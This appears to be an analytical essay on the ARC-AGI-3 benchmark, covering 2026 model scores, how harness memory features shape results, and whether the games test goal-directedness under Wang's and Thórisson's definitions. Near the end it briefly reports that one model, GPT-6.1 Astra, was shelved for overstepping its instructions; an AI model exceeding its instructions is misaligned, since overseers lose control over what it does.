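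Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the ARC Prize team's benchmark in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. The team credited better logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Whatever the cause, a player who already knows a game's rules would get an excellent action score without discovering anything in that game.

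The measure also doesn't count reasoning, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without using up an action. Wang counts time and computation among the resources that an intelligent system is short of, so for him a win that uses more of them counts for less. GPT-6 Astra's best run with ARC Prize's basic set-up cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, compared with about $13 a game before bonuses for the human testers.

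### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

No leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. The April version of the paper ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50 per cent. The original version ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that shows a model each new frame, passes on its chosen action and determines what the model can remember.

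With the Standard harness, the model keeps none of its reasoning from before the last move except the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the older parts of a long session.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best result on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, on the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with effort set to "none" (35.2 per cent) than to "low" (17.5 per cent). ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps a model that writes out its reasoning in its visible output leaves more of it in the notes.

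| Model | Release or test date, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, so they deserve some caution. Most figures in the other column are more reliable. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 97.72 per cent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but its scores for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match those from the Provider Adapter.

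The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, which makes it the better basis for ranking them. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The argument over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI reported that two general settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not.

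He had reason to draw the line there, because researchers at Duke University had studied three of the public games and then written a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game. The model still scored 0 on a further game with the harness. Much of the intelligence in the successful run presumably came from the researchers. Thórisson makes the same complaint about systems whose designers have worked out the subgoals in advance.

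Wang's distinction helps explain why the harness makes such a difference. Astra's parameters don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game has to be stored in its notes or its preserved reasoning. If the harness discards most of that, S can hardly rise. With a good memory, the model and harness together do learn quickly within a game. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. To measure S′, a tester could have the same system play fifty games in a row, keeping its memory throughout, and check whether it did better on the fiftieth than on the first. The published scores include no such test, so they don't show whether the learning lasts.

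### Finding a goal that somebody hid

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 is instructed to win and has to work out for itself what winning requires, such as a particular arrangement of coloured blocks. That arrangement is still a derived goal, because the agent pursues it in order to win. Similarly, a new waiter told only to keep the manager happy may notice that she inspects the glasses every evening, and start polishing them.

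A player can score some points without having to work out the goal, as the top two entries in a 2025 trial competition did on early versions of the games. The winner, a small neural network, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those, relying on chance to reach a win. It scored 12.58 per cent. The runner-up also relied on exploring widely. Squaring the action ratio keeps such scores low, so a high score is better evidence that the player was aiming at a goal.

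Astra's records are even better evidence. Its notes listed objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, including the ordered changes it still had to make to a puzzle's moving parts. That looks very much like producing subgoals and working through them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a similar record for people, who thought aloud while exploring the same kind of game. Researchers can use such records to compare what a player thought the aim was with what the player did next, which they can't do with a score alone.

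The games test only part of the ability to handle goals. The agent accepts a goal and forms others from it, but it doesn't have to compare two conflicting goals or give one up for a better one, because its only job is to meet each game's fixed winning condition. ARC Prize calls the goals "closed-ended" and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

A small change would bring the test much closer to Thórisson's definition. Once an agent has mastered a game, the tester could tell it to win without clicking on anything blue, or to steer the blocks into an arrangement the designers never treated as a win. The tester would count its actions as before. An agent that had only learned how to finish the level would struggle. Such a test could be informative because persistence and respect for constraints don't always improve together, as suggested by GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved for overstepping its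 instructions.

The ARC-AGI-3 games don't test whether a model has goals of its own, because the prompt supplies the overall goal. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude from their survey that current agents still depend on outside instructions and can't maintain goals by themselves over long periods, and perfect scores on the games wouldn't contradict this conclusion.

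If researchers deleted the sentence about winning from the prompt, the results would be hard to interpret. A model that still played to win might only have learned in training to try to win games. If it instead spent the session making patterns with the blocks, it would score zero, even though it might have pursued them with great skill. To interpret such results, researchers would need measures of goal-directedness that don't assume the tester's goal.

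The same problem arose with the human testers. The Foundation paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A few rushed through, abandoning hard games for easier ones, and the Foundation excluded their sessions from its analysis because they seemed to have misunderstood the incentives. Skipping hard games may have been a sensible way to earn more $5 bonuses. Excluding these sessions was reasonable because the Foundation wanted to know how people play when they try to solve each game, but it shows that the test relies on players having that goal and does not detect whether they do.

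### What Wang concedes

Wang admits that every school of AI, except probably the one that tries to copy the brain, tests its systems by "task accomplishing", which he also calls "goal achieving". This includes the schools that define intelligence without goals. He calls such tests the "greatest common factor" among the schools.

Wang concedes the measurement claim, or something close to it. His own proposal needs S, a score for success at tasks, before it can have S′. He accepts that every practical test has to use particular problems, that the choice of problems biases the result, and that no single test can therefore be conclusive. He rejects the original ARC puzzles as a test for NARS because they depend entirely on vision.

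Someone can use success to measure learning without defining intelligence as success. Similarly, a parent can find out how fast a child is growing by comparing two measurements of height, but a tall child may have stopped growing.

Wang's test does not fully match his definition, however, and the mismatch supports his opponents. By his definition, the gardener who lost her beans to a freak frost was still adapting well, but a tester who measured S′ would record a sharp decline because her harvest fell to nothing. Sensible learners should usually do better over many seasons and crops, which may be why Wang wants a variety of tests. In any one test, though, his measure favours learning that improves results, as a goal-based definition would.
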